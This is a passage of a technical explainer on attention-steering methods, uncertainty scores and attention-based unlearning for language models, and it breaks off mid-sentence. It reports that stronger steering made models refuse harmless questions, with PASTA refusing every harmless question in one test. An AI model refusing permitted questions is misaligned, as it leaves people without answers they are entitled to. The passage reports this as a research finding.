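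Their method, SAR, measures relevance by deletion. A separate model, a version of RoBERTa trained to compare sentences, rates the similarity $g$ of the prompt and answer with and without one token of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The relevance of that token and its normalised share are

$$R_i = 1 - \big| g(x \cup s,\; x \cup s \setminus \{z_i\}) \big|, \qquad \tilde R_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n},$$

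and the token-level uncertainty score is

$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_i \tilde R_i \,\big(-\log p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x)\big).$$

Suppose a model is asked for the ratio of mass to volume and answers "density of matter", with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three tokens. Their negative logarithms are 0.223, 1.609 and 0.693, so the predictive entropy is 2.526, and "of" contributes 64 percent of it. If the similarity after deleting each token is 0.30, 0.98 and 0.92, the relevances are one minus these values, or 0.70, 0.02 and 0.08, and the normalised shares are 0.875, 0.025 and 0.100. TokenSAR multiplies each negative logarithm by its share and adds the results, which gives 0.195 + 0.040 + 0.069 = 0.305. Swapping the first two probabilities makes "density" the least certain token instead of "of". The predictive entropy stays at 2.526, but TokenSAR rises to 1.483.

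SAR doesn't change the transformer's attention or its answer. The formulas contain no queries, keys or attention weights, and the software applies them to probabilities that the model has already produced. "Attention" in the title is a metaphor for how much each token counts in the uncertainty score. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) correctly describes the method as a relevance-weighted sum of negative log-probabilities. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on unlearning, describes it as a method that "reallocates attention toward salient tokens" while the model runs, to make its predictions more confident. That is wrong, because SAR only measures confidence.

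The second half of SAR compares whole answers. The model answers the same question $K$ times, usually five, and an answer counts as less uncertain if the others resemble it:

$$\text{SentSAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j -\log\Big( p(s_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p(s_k \mid x)\Big).$$

Duan and colleagues set $t = 0.001$, which multiplies the agreement term by a thousand, though results hardly changed at $t = 1$. Full SAR uses the same formula with each probability $p$ replaced by $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$. In the three-token example, the answer's probability is 0.08 in both cases, but the values that replace it are 0.74 and 0.23.

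The table reports each score's AUROC, averaged over eight combinations of model and dataset in each column. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. It measures only how well a score ranks answers, not whether the score is calibrated. The columns use different thresholds for counting an answer as correct, so values can be compared only within a column.

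| Uncertainty score | Models without chat training | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.643 | 0.675 |
| The same, divided by answer length | 0.712 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.653 |
| TokenSAR | 0.715 | 0.678 |
| SentSAR | 0.696 | 0.727 |
| SAR | 0.742 | 0.724 |

Semantic entropy, the most recent of the earlier methods in the table, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. SAR beat it by 0.011 in the first column and 0.071 in the second. For chat models, predictive entropy was the stronger baseline, and SAR beat it by 0.049. The contribution of token relevance is much less clear. TokenSAR is a weighted average, so it is most similar to length-normalised entropy, which weights every token equally. TokenSAR beat length-normalised entropy by 0.034 for chat models, but predictive entropy, which is a plain sum, was already better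 there. In both columns, TokenSAR beat the better of these two simple scores by only 0.003, so for chat models nearly all of SAR's advantage came from comparing answers.

SAR depends somewhat on the model that judges similarity. With OPT-13b, replacing RoBERTa with smaller or less suitable models lowered the AUROC from 0.753 to between 0.733 and 0.741, still above the 0.725 of semantic entropy. The main drawback is the time that sampling takes. SentSAR took 7.86 seconds per question to generate and compare five answers, while predictive entropy took 5.28 seconds with five answers. With only two answers, SentSAR took 2.64 seconds and still ranked answers better than predictive entropy did with five. TokenSAR can work from a single answer but needs one similarity comparison for every token in it. All versions require the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

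The method has become a common baseline since Duan and colleagues published it at the ACL conference in 2024. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) included all three versions in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still lists TokenSAR among current methods. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) also used all three as baselines in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, but they object to the computational overhead, which they rate as medium for TokenSAR and high for SentSAR and full SAR. They also note that all three need an external model. Vashurin and colleagues likewise rate the computation for SentSAR and full SAR as high, but they rate it as low for TokenSAR.

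Cao and colleagues also address a problem that relevance weighting does not solve. A model may divide its probability between "TV" and "television", which makes it look unsure although both words mean the same thing. TokenSAR would give this token a high weight because it carries the meaning, so the split between the two words would count almost fully toward the score. Cao and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings before computing the score. Their method needs only one answer and no second model. In tests on six language models, it ranked answers about as well as the leading methods.

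### Masking a token and measuring the entropy

Tan and colleagues want importance scores for a different purpose. They train a model to forget facts by lowering its attention to the tokens that carry them, so they first have to find those tokens. They present their estimator as building on SAR, but it measures something else. SAR deletes a token from the answer and measures the change in meaning. Their formula masks a token of the input and measures the change in the model's certainty:

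$$I(t_i) = \phi\big(P_\theta(y \mid x)\big) - \phi\big(P_\theta(y \mid x_{-i})\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the predictive entropy and $x_{-i}$ is the input with token $t_i$ masked. Tan and colleagues write that a higher score means the token contributes more to the model's certainty, but the formula as printed does the reverse. If a token makes the model more certain, masking it raises the entropy, so the second term exceeds the first and the score is negative.

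For example, suppose the prompt is the three tokens "capital Peru maybe", and the model gives Lima a probability of 0.9 and Cusco 0.1. The entropy of this distribution is 0.325 nats.

| Masked token | Probability of Lima | Entropy | Score as printed | Score with the terms exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.368 | 0.368 |
| capital | 0.70 | 0.611 | −0.286 | 0.286 |
| maybe | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.127 | −0.127 |

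The printed formula ranks "maybe" first and "Peru" last. Exchanging the two terms gives the meaning that Tan and colleagues state:

$$I(t_i) = \phi\big(P_\theta(y \mid x_{-i})\big) - \phi\big(P_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

The error may be only in the printed formula. If the code has it too, training would suppress many tokens that contribute nothing to the fact and leave alone those that contribute most. The success of the training doesn't show whether the code is correct, because the method selects 60 percent of the tokens in each sample by default, and the top 60 percent of a reversed ranking still includes a third of the tokens that the correct ranking would select. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the corrected order and check it on a sentence where the important word is obvious.

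Even with the right sign, entropy misses some important tokens. Masking "not" in "Which of these is not a mammal?" may turn one confident answer into another without changing the entropy. Comparing the two output distributions, for instance with KL divergence, which measures how much they differ, would detect the change. Repetition also causes errors. If a prompt names Peru twice, masking either mention may change little, so both get low scores. The method is also slow because each token needs its own run. A 200-token sample takes 201 runs, although the software can process many together.

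Tan and colleagues used this estimator in only one of their two main tests. For ToFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, they used a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word by its grammatical type, and counted nouns, verbs, proper nouns and other content words as important. The sign problem therefore does not affect their ToFU results. Tagging is fast and does not require running the language model, but it does not account for what the question is about. It marks all nouns as important and may miss a small word, such as "before", that decides the answer.

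Tan and colleagues applied the entropy formula to TDEC, a benchmark built from text that models saw in training, because tagging is unreliable on its web addresses, code fragments, metadata and emails. They report that their unlearning method worked better on ToFU than on TDEC, and they identify estimating token importance as the bottleneck on such noisy text, which has little grammar or context. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the two tests also differed in the models, the estimator and how the models had learned the material. They also did not check the selected tokens against human judgements of which ones carried the information.

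## Reweighting attention while the model runs

After someone marks part of the text, the software converts it into token positions and attaches a hook to the attention layers. In each chosen head, the hook adds a bias to the scores of the marked tokens or subtracts a bias from the scores of all the others. It repeats this for every token the model generates. When the answer is complete, the software removes the hook.

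The published methods differ in how they set the bias, how large they make it and which heads they apply it to.

### PASTA and the search for the right heads

Later methods mostly define themselves against PASTA, which dates from 2023. If $G$ is the set of marked tokens, *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* gives the new weights in a steered head as

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in G,\\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \notin G,\end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j\in G} a_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j\notin G} a_{ij}.$$

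At the default $\alpha = 0.01$, every unmarked token's weight shrinks a hundredfold before renormalisation. Multiplying the marked weights by 100 would have the same effect, but shrinking the others is numerically more stable. Results changed little with $\alpha$, but $\alpha = 0$ should be avoided because it removes the rest of the prompt from the steered heads.

Boosting the instruction this strongly in all heads can give worse results than leaving the model alone. This happened when LLaMA-7B had to read a short biography and return the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The effect of boosting a single head or layer also varied widely. PASTA therefore profiles the heads first. It boosts one head at a time on about 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks, ranks the heads by the model's performance, and keeps those that rank near the top for every task. LLaMA-7B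 has 1,024 heads, so profiling it on four tasks takes about four million runs, but each model needs profiling only once. The paper recommends steering 50 to 150 heads.

Reweighting attention raised LLaMA-7B's average score from 67.3 to 95.5 percent when the heads were profiled on all four test tasks. The average was 85.9 percent when profiling left out the task being tested. Without reweighting, the model averaged 73.5 percent with three worked examples in the prompt.

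PASTA can improve a model's formatting while making its answers less accurate, which the averages don't show. GPT-J, another open model, produced valid JSON in 28.8 percent of cases without PASTA and 91.5 percent with it, but the share of outputs with the correct occupation fell from 25.1 to 18.6 percent. The effect was milder in LLaMA-7B when the profiling had left out the JSON task. Valid JSON rose from 60.0 to 88.2 percent, while correct occupations fell from 54.9 to 49.1 percent. Accuracy probably fell because more attention to the formatting instruction left less for the biography, which contained the answer. Steering more heads made the model follow instructions more closely, but beyond some number of heads, its answers became less accurate and more repetitive.

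### SpotLight and the heads that ignored the instruction

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, wanted to avoid profiling and to intervene only where an instruction gets too little attention. Their method, SpotLight, works in every head of every layer. For each receiving position $i$ it computes the attention mass $p_i$ of the marked span and compares it with a target $\psi$, which they set to 0.1. If the mass is below the target, SpotLight adds

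$$b_i = \ln\frac{\psi}{p_i}$$

to the score of every token in the span. Otherwise it does nothing. Positions before the span cannot attend to it, so their mass is zero, the ratio is undefined and the software has to skip them.

The bias multiplies the span's mass by $\psi/p_i$, which brings it to exactly $\psi$ before renormalisation. The other tokens still hold $1-p_i$, so the total is $1+\psi-p_i$, and dividing by it gives

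$$p_i' = \frac{\psi}{1+\psi-p_i}.$$

Venkateswaran and Contractor show that the new mass always lies between $\psi/(1+\psi)$ and $\psi$, so the target $\psi$ is the most a boost can produce. SpotLight, which Guardieiro and colleagues describe as enforcing a minimum share of attention, guarantees only $\psi/(1+\psi)$.

That lower bound explains why SpotLight changes a head most when the head gives the instruction little attention. With a target of 0.3, a head that gives the instruction 0.1 percent of its attention gets a 300-fold boost, and a head that gives it 0.0001 percent gets a 300,000-fold boost. The boost raises both weights to 0.3, and renormalizing brings them to 23 percent. But a head may give an instruction little attention because it has another function, such as linking a pronoun to a name, or because it has nothing to do on this text and leaves its weight on the attention sink.

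Suppose an idle head gives 95 percent of its weight to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 percent to an instruction whose value vectors have length 2 and point the same way. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the instruction one of length 0.002. SpotLight with a target of 0.3 changes these lengths to 0.073 and 0.46. The head, which previously added very little to the residual stream, now adds mainly instruction content.

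SpotLight did well in its own tests at the low target of 0.1. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters followed every instruction in 43 percent of these prompts on average, which rose to 44 percent with PASTA and 51 percent with SpotLight. Another language model had first rewritten the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, and a real user's prompt may not separate them. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 50 percent to 52 with PASTA and 55 with SpotLight. The marked text was the two supporting facts, taken from the dataset's labels, so the result applies when someone already knows where the answer is.

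Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested which heads to steer. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering all heads in all layers worked best, while steering one layer or one head in one layer often did worse than no steering. This seems to contradict PASTA's result for all heads, but PASTA steers much more strongly. It takes a head from 5 percent to 84 percent, whereas SpotLight at 0.1 never takes a head above 10 percent. Steering every head may be harmful only when the boost is strong.

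Another of their comparisons needs the same caution. They report that adding a bias to the scores works better than scaling the finished weights, especially at high targets. The place of the edit cannot explain the difference, since the two are identical after renormalisation. But the second version scales the weights "to match the target", and matching it exactly takes a larger factor,

$$m_i = \frac{\psi\,(1-p_i)}{p_i\,(1-\psi)}.$$

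For a span with 5 percent of the attention mass and a target of 0.3, this factor is 8.1, compared with 6 for SpotLight's rule. At a target of 0.8, it is 76, compared with SpotLight's 16. The comparison was probably between a weaker and a stronger boost.

### InstABoost and a fixed boost in every head

Guardieiro and colleagues' InstABoost adds one constant $B$ to the scores of all instruction tokens in every head and layer. This multiplies their weights by $M = e^B$ before renormalisation. It needs no profiling, and the user chooses only the strength. The table shows how each rule affects heads that start with different amounts of attention on the instruction.

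| Instruction's mass before | InstABoost, $M = 6$ | SpotLight, $\psi = 0.3$ | PASTA, $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

A sixfold boost barely affects a head that hardly attends to the instruction and has its largest effects on heads that already attend to it. Guardieiro and colleagues say this is why InstABoost doesn't need head selection. SpotLight brings all three heads to nearly the same level of attention to the instruction. In the head that attends to the instruction most, PASTA leaves almost no attention for the rest of the prompt, so the choice of heads to steer matters a great deal. InstABoost and SpotLight agree in the middle row because 0.3 divided by 0.05 is 6, the same factor as the boost.

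The bottom row also shows that SpotLight changes attentive heads the least of the three methods. It leaves 71 percent of such a head's attention for the user's question and other text, compared with 33 percent for InstABoost. If SpotLight makes a model attend too little to the question, the many heads in the top row are the more likely cause.

### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues support their choice with a theory based on an earlier framework called Logicbreaks. The theory treats a prompt as a collection of if-then rules. Some rules come from the instruction, and the rest come from the other text and the model's earlier steps. At each step, the model attends equally to all rules whose conditions hold and adds up their conclusions. A conclusion counts as established if its total reaches two thirds.

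Suppose $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply. Up to a common scale, a boost of $M$ gives each instruction rule a weight of $M/(mM+k)$ and each other rule a weight of $1/(mM+k)$. For the other text to make the model drop an established fact, or accept one that no rule supports, it has to push harder than before by the factor

$$\frac{mM+k}{m+k}.$$

With two instruction rules, eight others and a sixfold boost, the factor is 20/10, so the other text must push twice as hard. But the boost also halves the weight of each of the eight other rules, from 1/10 to 1/20, and some of them may be details the model needs to answer. A boost weakens the context by the same factor that it strengthens the protection. In this theory, it is harmless only while the weights of the useful details stay above the threshold.

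The formula also predicts that a fixed boost has less effect in long texts. With 98 other rules instead of eight, the factor is only 1.1. Each step of the model's output adds at least one rule to $k$, so the protection should fade as an answer gets longer.

To test the theory, Guardieiro and colleagues used a small transformer trained on logic puzzles and added text meant to disrupt its reasoning. The larger the boost, the more often they had to repeat the disruptive text before it worked. On undisturbed puzzles, accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent at $B = 2.5$, roughly a twelvefold boost. This supports the theory, but in a setting very close to its assumptions. In a language model, relevant tokens do not start with equal scores, and an instruction such as "sound sad" is hard to write as an if-then rule.

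The theory's proof that a high target $\psi$ makes SpotLight suppress useful context has a gap. It assumes that the instruction receives at least $\psi$ of the attention after the boost, but under SpotLight's formula the instruction receives at most $\psi$ whenever the method intervenes. In a head that had ignored the instruction, even a target close to 1 leaves about half the attention on other tokens. A high target can still do harm, but the proof does not establish the theorem's threshold.

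### What the fifteen-task test found

Guardieiro and colleagues then compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Thirteen of the 15 tasks use ordinary instructions. Of these, six tell the model to answer with a given emotion, four tell it to answer as if it sought power or wealth, one asks for polite continuations of text that tends to produce toxic ones, and two ask factual questions. The table gives the success rates in percent and the average fluency, which another language model rated from 0 to 2.

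| Measure | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Success, power and wealth | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Success, avoiding toxicity | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Success, factual questions | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Fluency, emotion | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
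| Fluency, power and wealth | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| Fluency, avoiding toxicity | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

All three methods clearly helped with emotion, where the best activation-steering method succeeded only 52.7 percent of the time. The gains came from four of the six emotions, because the instruction alone reached 98 percent for disgust and 100 percent for surprise, leaving little or no room for improvement. For fear, the instruction alone succeeded 50 percent of the time, and both SpotLight and InstABoost raised this to 92 percent.

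For power and wealth, InstABoost and PASTA beat the instruction alone, while SpotLight did worse. Plain prompting did as well as any method on toxicity and factual questions. For toxicity, the difference between 64 and 62 percent is two test prompts out of 100. In the trivia test, the instruction was to give the correct, factual answer. It contained no information the model could use, and the score was 52 percent with or without it. InstABoost left the score at 52, PASTA lowered it to 46 and SpotLight to 43. Boosting attention to the instruction can't supply a fact, and here it moved attention away from the question.

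InstABoost never did much worse than plain prompting, partly because of how the methods were tuned. Guardieiro and colleagues chose its strength for each task from a range of 1 to 20, where 1 is the same as plain prompting. SpotLight's lowest setting was a target of 0.1, and PASTA had one fixed setting, so InstABoost was the only method that tuning could turn off on tasks where boosting didn't help.

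The tests also measured relevance, meaning whether the model tried to answer the question, correctly or not. On sadness and on open-ended questions about power, the two tasks that Guardieiro and colleagues discuss in most detail, SpotLight's relevance fell steeply as its target rose, while InstABoost's fell little. When asked to define art in a sad voice, the model gave a gloomy definition with SpotLight's target at 0.2. At 0.4, it only said how sad it was to be answering and never mentioned art. With InstABoost, it still answered the question at $M = 19$, though less fluently than at $M = 3$.

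The emotion scores come from a classifier that checked only the emotion in each reply, so a sad reply unrelated to the question counted as a success. The tuning required an average fluency of at least 1 but set no minimum for relevance. SpotLight's 92.7 percent success rate may therefore include irrelevant replies.

At its usual target of 0.1, SpotLight seems to do less damage. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared its replies with the unmodified model's using a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. On three sets of instruction-following prompts, the reward model rated SpotLight's replies better 49 to 58 percent of the time. They did find another kind of over-focus. When the marked instruction listed topics to refuse, a higher target made models also refuse more harmless questions. In one of their tests, PASTA made two models refuse every harmless question.

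### Why fast attention code is an obstacle

Speed and memory also matter when choosing a rule. FlashAttention processes the table of attention weights in small blocks and keeps only running totals, so it never stores the full table. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, one head's table has 19 million entries, one for each pair of tokens. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer, so one layer's tables for ten such prompts take about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Holding two copies would explain most of the extra 23 gigabytes that PASTA used when Li and colleagues ran it on ten prompts of about this length.

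PASTA needs the full table of attention weights because it rewrites the finished weights. SpotLight adds its bias before the softmax, but it must first measure how much attention the span already gets, and the published version calculates this from the finished weights. In principle it needs only one total per head and position, so better software might avoid the table. As published, SpotLight slowed generation by 3 to 33 percent, depending on the model and dataset. Venkateswaran and Contractor note that it also rules out some caching and uses more memory. InstABoost's constant bias is the easiest to combine with a fast attention routine, provided the routine accepts a bias, although the code in Guardieiro and colleagues' paper also edits the finished weights.

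### Editing the keys of marked tokens

The fast routine takes queries, keys and values as input, so software can change the keys first and leave the routine alone. Li and colleagues presented two methods of this kind at the ICLR conference in 2026. The simpler one, SEKA, replaces the key of each marked token with

$$k_j' = k_j + g P k_j,$$

where $P$ projects onto a few directions and $g$ is a gain. The score becomes

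$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + \frac{g\, q_i \cdot P k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

To find the directions, Li and colleagues wrote artificial passages and recorded the keys of the answer tokens under three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with a question it answers, and the passage with an unrelated question. For each head, they multiplied the keys from the first condition with those from the second and averaged the products into a matrix. They then used a singular value decomposition to rank the matrix's directions by strength, and $P$ keeps the strongest. The full method adds a second projection, built from the unrelated questions, with its own gain. SEKA steers only the heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and unrelated questions, and most of these heads are in the middle and later layers.

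Unlike a constant bias, the added term depends on the query and can be negative. Suppose the part of a score inside the chosen directions is 1.0 and the part outside is 0.5. A gain of 0.5 raises the total from 1.5 to 2.0. For another query, the inside part may be −1.0 with the same outside part, and the same edit lowers the total from −0.5 to −1.0. SEKA therefore does not guarantee that a marked token gains attention. It raises the token's score for queries that already matched it in those directions and lowers the score when the inside part is negative.

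Li and colleagues tested SEKA on CounterFact, where the prompt gives an old fact and then a new one that replaces it. The software marks the new fact, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Unmodified | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
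| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 92.5 |

Both key-editing methods score close to the maximum, but the test is easy because the marked span contains the answer and the model only has to prefer it to one alternative.

For some models, the learned directions contribute less than the table suggests. Qwen3-4B still scored 95.0 percent with random directions in the same heads, keeping more than nine tenths of the gain. On average, a random projection keeps a fixed fraction of the match between query and key, so it roughly amplifies the token's existing score. That may be enough for a token the model already tended to use. On Gemma3-12B, random directions reached only 63.1 percent. Head selection also mattered. On a test that required gender-neutral pronouns, Qwen3-4B scored 90.5 percent unmodified and 37.0 percent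 with random directions in all heads.

Speed is the clearest advantage. SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt, against PASTA's 1.03, even while steering 175 of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value heads.

Marking the right region still matters. Li and colleagues also gave models 30 passages, one of which held the answer. Models tend to do worst here when that passage is in the middle. Marking roughly passages 5 to 25 raised scores for the middle positions, often above those for the two ends. Marking all 30 slightly worsened the drop in the middle. PASTA mostly scored below the unmodified model with either marking.

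### Choosing directions for each prompt

SEKA's directions and gains suit one kind of task, so a user may have to tune them again for the next. AdaSEKA stores four sets of directions, learned from four datasets, and mixes them for each prompt. In each head it takes the query $q$ of the last prompt token and computes, for each set $m$,

$$c_m = \sum_{r=1}^{5} (q \cdot u_m^{(r)})\, \sigma_m^{(r)},$$

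where the $u_m^{(r)}$ are the five strongest directions and the $\sigma_m^{(r)}$ their strengths. It divides all four results by the largest absolute value among them and adds up the four projections with these coefficients.

In the printed formula, the mixture depends partly on an arbitrary sign. A singular value decomposition can return either a direction or its opposite, since both describe the same axis. The projection is the same either way, but $q \cdot u_m^{(r)}$ changes sign, which changes the mixture. Anyone who reimplements AdaSEKA should therefore fix a sign convention.

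AdaSEKA's mixing helped most with pronouns, where Gemma3-4B scored 41.3 percent unmodified, 81.5 with SEKA and 93.8 with AdaSEKA. It was less reliable on Gemma3-12B, where AdaSEKA scored below SEKA on CounterFact and pronouns. AdaSEKA also added 0.27 seconds per prompt and, in batches of ten, 15.6 gigabytes of memory, which removes part of the reason for editing keys.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, change how SEKA finds its directions. The strongest directions in the keys for relevant questions may be just as strong for unrelated ones, in which case they reflect the general structure of text and say nothing about relevance. PRISM-Δ therefore subtracts before it decomposes. If $H$, $H^+$ and $H^-$ hold the keys of $N$ examples under the three conditions, it uses

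$$\Omega_\Delta = \frac{1}{N} H^\top (H^+ - H^-).$$

A direction that behaves the same way for both kinds of question adds nothing to this matrix, however strong it is. A variant also edits the values.

PRISM-Δ also replaces SEKA's threshold for heads with a continuous weight,

$$w = \ln\left(1 + e^{D-\delta}\right),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between a head's keys under relevant and unrelated questions, and $\delta$ is a constant. Ge and colleagues say that this lets weak but useful heads contribute at reduced strength. The reduction is small, though, at the values they report. In Qwen3-4B, $D$ averages about 0.175 in the middle layers. With $\delta = 0.08$, such a head gets a weight of 0.74, and a head with no signal at all gets 0.65. Such a flat function would also explain why PRISM-Δ's accuracy hardly changes with $\delta$, a property they present as robustness.

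PRISM-Δ improves modestly on SEKA. Qwen3-4B named a person's occupation from a biography with 79.8 percent accuracy unmodified, 90.9 percent with SEKA and 92.4 percent with PRISM-Δ. Neither the new directions nor the new weights helped alone, but together they added 0.9 points to an otherwise identical method. On CounterFact, PRISM-Δ scored 98.1 to 99.2 percent across five models, never more than 0.2 points below SEKA. Its larger benefit may be that the text is less repetitive than with SEKA. A measure of variety in word sequences started at 4.64 and fell by 0.96 with SEKA and by 0.50 with PRISM-Δ.

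Ge and colleagues report that their methods match or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, but they exclude AdaSEKA from that count. On the pronoun test with Gemma3-4B, their better variant scored 90.2 percent, below AdaSEKA's 93.8 percent. PRISM-Δ also added 0.30 seconds to a run that takes 1.18 seconds unmodified, while SEKA added 0.01 seconds on the same machine.

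Both SEKA and PRISM-Δ need a gain tuned for each model and task. For pronouns on Gemma3-12B, the best gain was negative for both methods, which weakened the "relevant" part of the marked keys. Because the match between query and key can be negative, a negative gain may still raise attention. A larger gain therefore does not necessarily give more emphasis.

### Capitals, asterisks and repetition

A user without access to the model's internals can still emphasise text by typing it differently. Dillitzer and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, capitalising the target text raised its share of attention by about 2 percentage points on average. When the rest of the prompt was in lower case, accuracy rose by 1.85 points. Across all the standard language models they tested, capitalising the target improved average accuracy by up to 8.95 points. A user would probably see smaller gains, because the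 researchers used the benchmark's labels to capitalise the correct answer.

Alternating case, as in "wRoNg", attracted even more attention (2.77 points in Qwen2.5-7B). But it lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points in that model and 14 points in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because it splits words into unfamiliar tokens. Adding a bias to the attention scores avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

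The effect of asterisks and quotation marks depends heavily on the model. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, putting the JSON instruction in asterisks reduced LLaMA-7B's valid outputs from 60.0 to 18.6 percent, and quotation marks reduced them to 4.6 percent. Some newer models respond better. With Qwen3-14B, for example, asterisks worked about as well as key editing on the occupation task. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemma3-4B did slightly worse on pronouns with asterisks than without, and key editing improved its pronoun scores more than any other model's.

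Repeating an instruction is another option that needs no special access. When Venkateswaran and Contractor gave instructions once at the start of a five-turn conversation, accuracy fell by about 20 percent by the last turn. Repeating them at every turn cut the fall to about 5 percent. SpotLight helped in both cases, so it can be combined with repetition.

Models that reason at length before they answer may respond differently to these methods. In the two text-only reasoning models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, capitals had little effect on attention and typically changed accuracy by less than half a point. The main tests of PASTA, SpotLight, InstABoost and the key-editing methods all used models that answer directly. A long chain of reasoning adds many tokens that compete with the instruction, so the theory of competing rules predicts that a constant boost will have a weaker effect.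 SpotLight would raise its bias as the instruction's share of attention fell, which might preserve the instruction's influence or disrupt heads that the model needs for its reasoning.

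## Training a model to forget by changing its attention

Published weights don't include a run-time hook, so a developer who wants to release a model without certain facts has to remove them by training. Zare Zade and colleagues make a similar objection to unlearning methods that act only at run time. Three recent methods train a model to forget by changing its attention. Attention Shifting trains a model to give less attention weight to the words that carry a fact. Attention Smoothing Unlearning trains it to imitate a copy of itself with flattened attention. SIEVE shrinks the value vectors and sets no target for the attention weights.

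### The forget loss and the retain loss

Unlearning by training uses a forget set, with the material the model should lose, and a retain set, with material it should keep. Each set has its own loss, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$w\,L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}} .$$

Ordinary training lowers $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The simplest forget loss reverses this, using gradient ascent to raise $-\log p$, which has no upper limit. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.01 raises $-\log p$ by 4.6, and lowering $p$ further to 0.0001 raises it by another 4.6, even though the model stopped giving the answer long before. The training keeps changing parameters that other answers depend on, and the model can lose the ability to write coherently. When Zare Zade and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 20 invented authors and then asked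 about one of them, the model wrote the word "full" over and over.

Later methods slow the process down or give the model a definite target. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates once an answer has become much less likely than in the original model. Other methods train the model to refuse, or to spread its probability evenly over all tokens. But in the same test, a model trained to refuse questions about the 20 authors also answered "I'm not sure" about an author it was supposed to remember.

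The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retained answers or the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's. The forget and retain losses act on the same parameters, so they can conflict. Tan and colleagues measured the cosine between the directions in which the two losses pushed their adapters' parameters. It fell to about −0.3 early in training, so a step that improved one loss tended to worsen the other, and then rose towards zero as training continued.

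### TOFU and forget quality

Tan et al. and Zare Zade et al. both test their methods on *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all 4,000 answers and then has to forget the forget set, which is the answers about some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can have learned about them only from the benchmark. A second model, trained without the forget set, has therefore learned nothing about those authors. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles this second model.

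The measurement starts from the truth ratio of each forget question,

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the correct answer, reworded}},$$

with every probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about the author should give a ratio near 1. As *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained one. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A value near 1 means that the test can't tell the two models apart.

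In *TOFU*, models that had all trained without the forget data had forget quality scores of 0.77 to 0.99 when compared with one another. But forget quality is a p-value, not a distance, so small differences between models can produce large differences in the score. With 100 questions, a forget quality of 0.89 corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.08 between the two cumulative distributions, and 0.17 to a gap of about 0.16. Neither gap would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Forget quality also changes significantly depending on whether the test uses the original answers or reworded ones, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

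### Attention Shifting and its target map

Attention Shifting, the method of Tan and colleagues, first marks the fact-bearing tokens in each forget example, which on TOFU are the content words. The original model then processes the example, and the software records the attention weights $a_{ij}$ in every layer and head. From these it computes a target,

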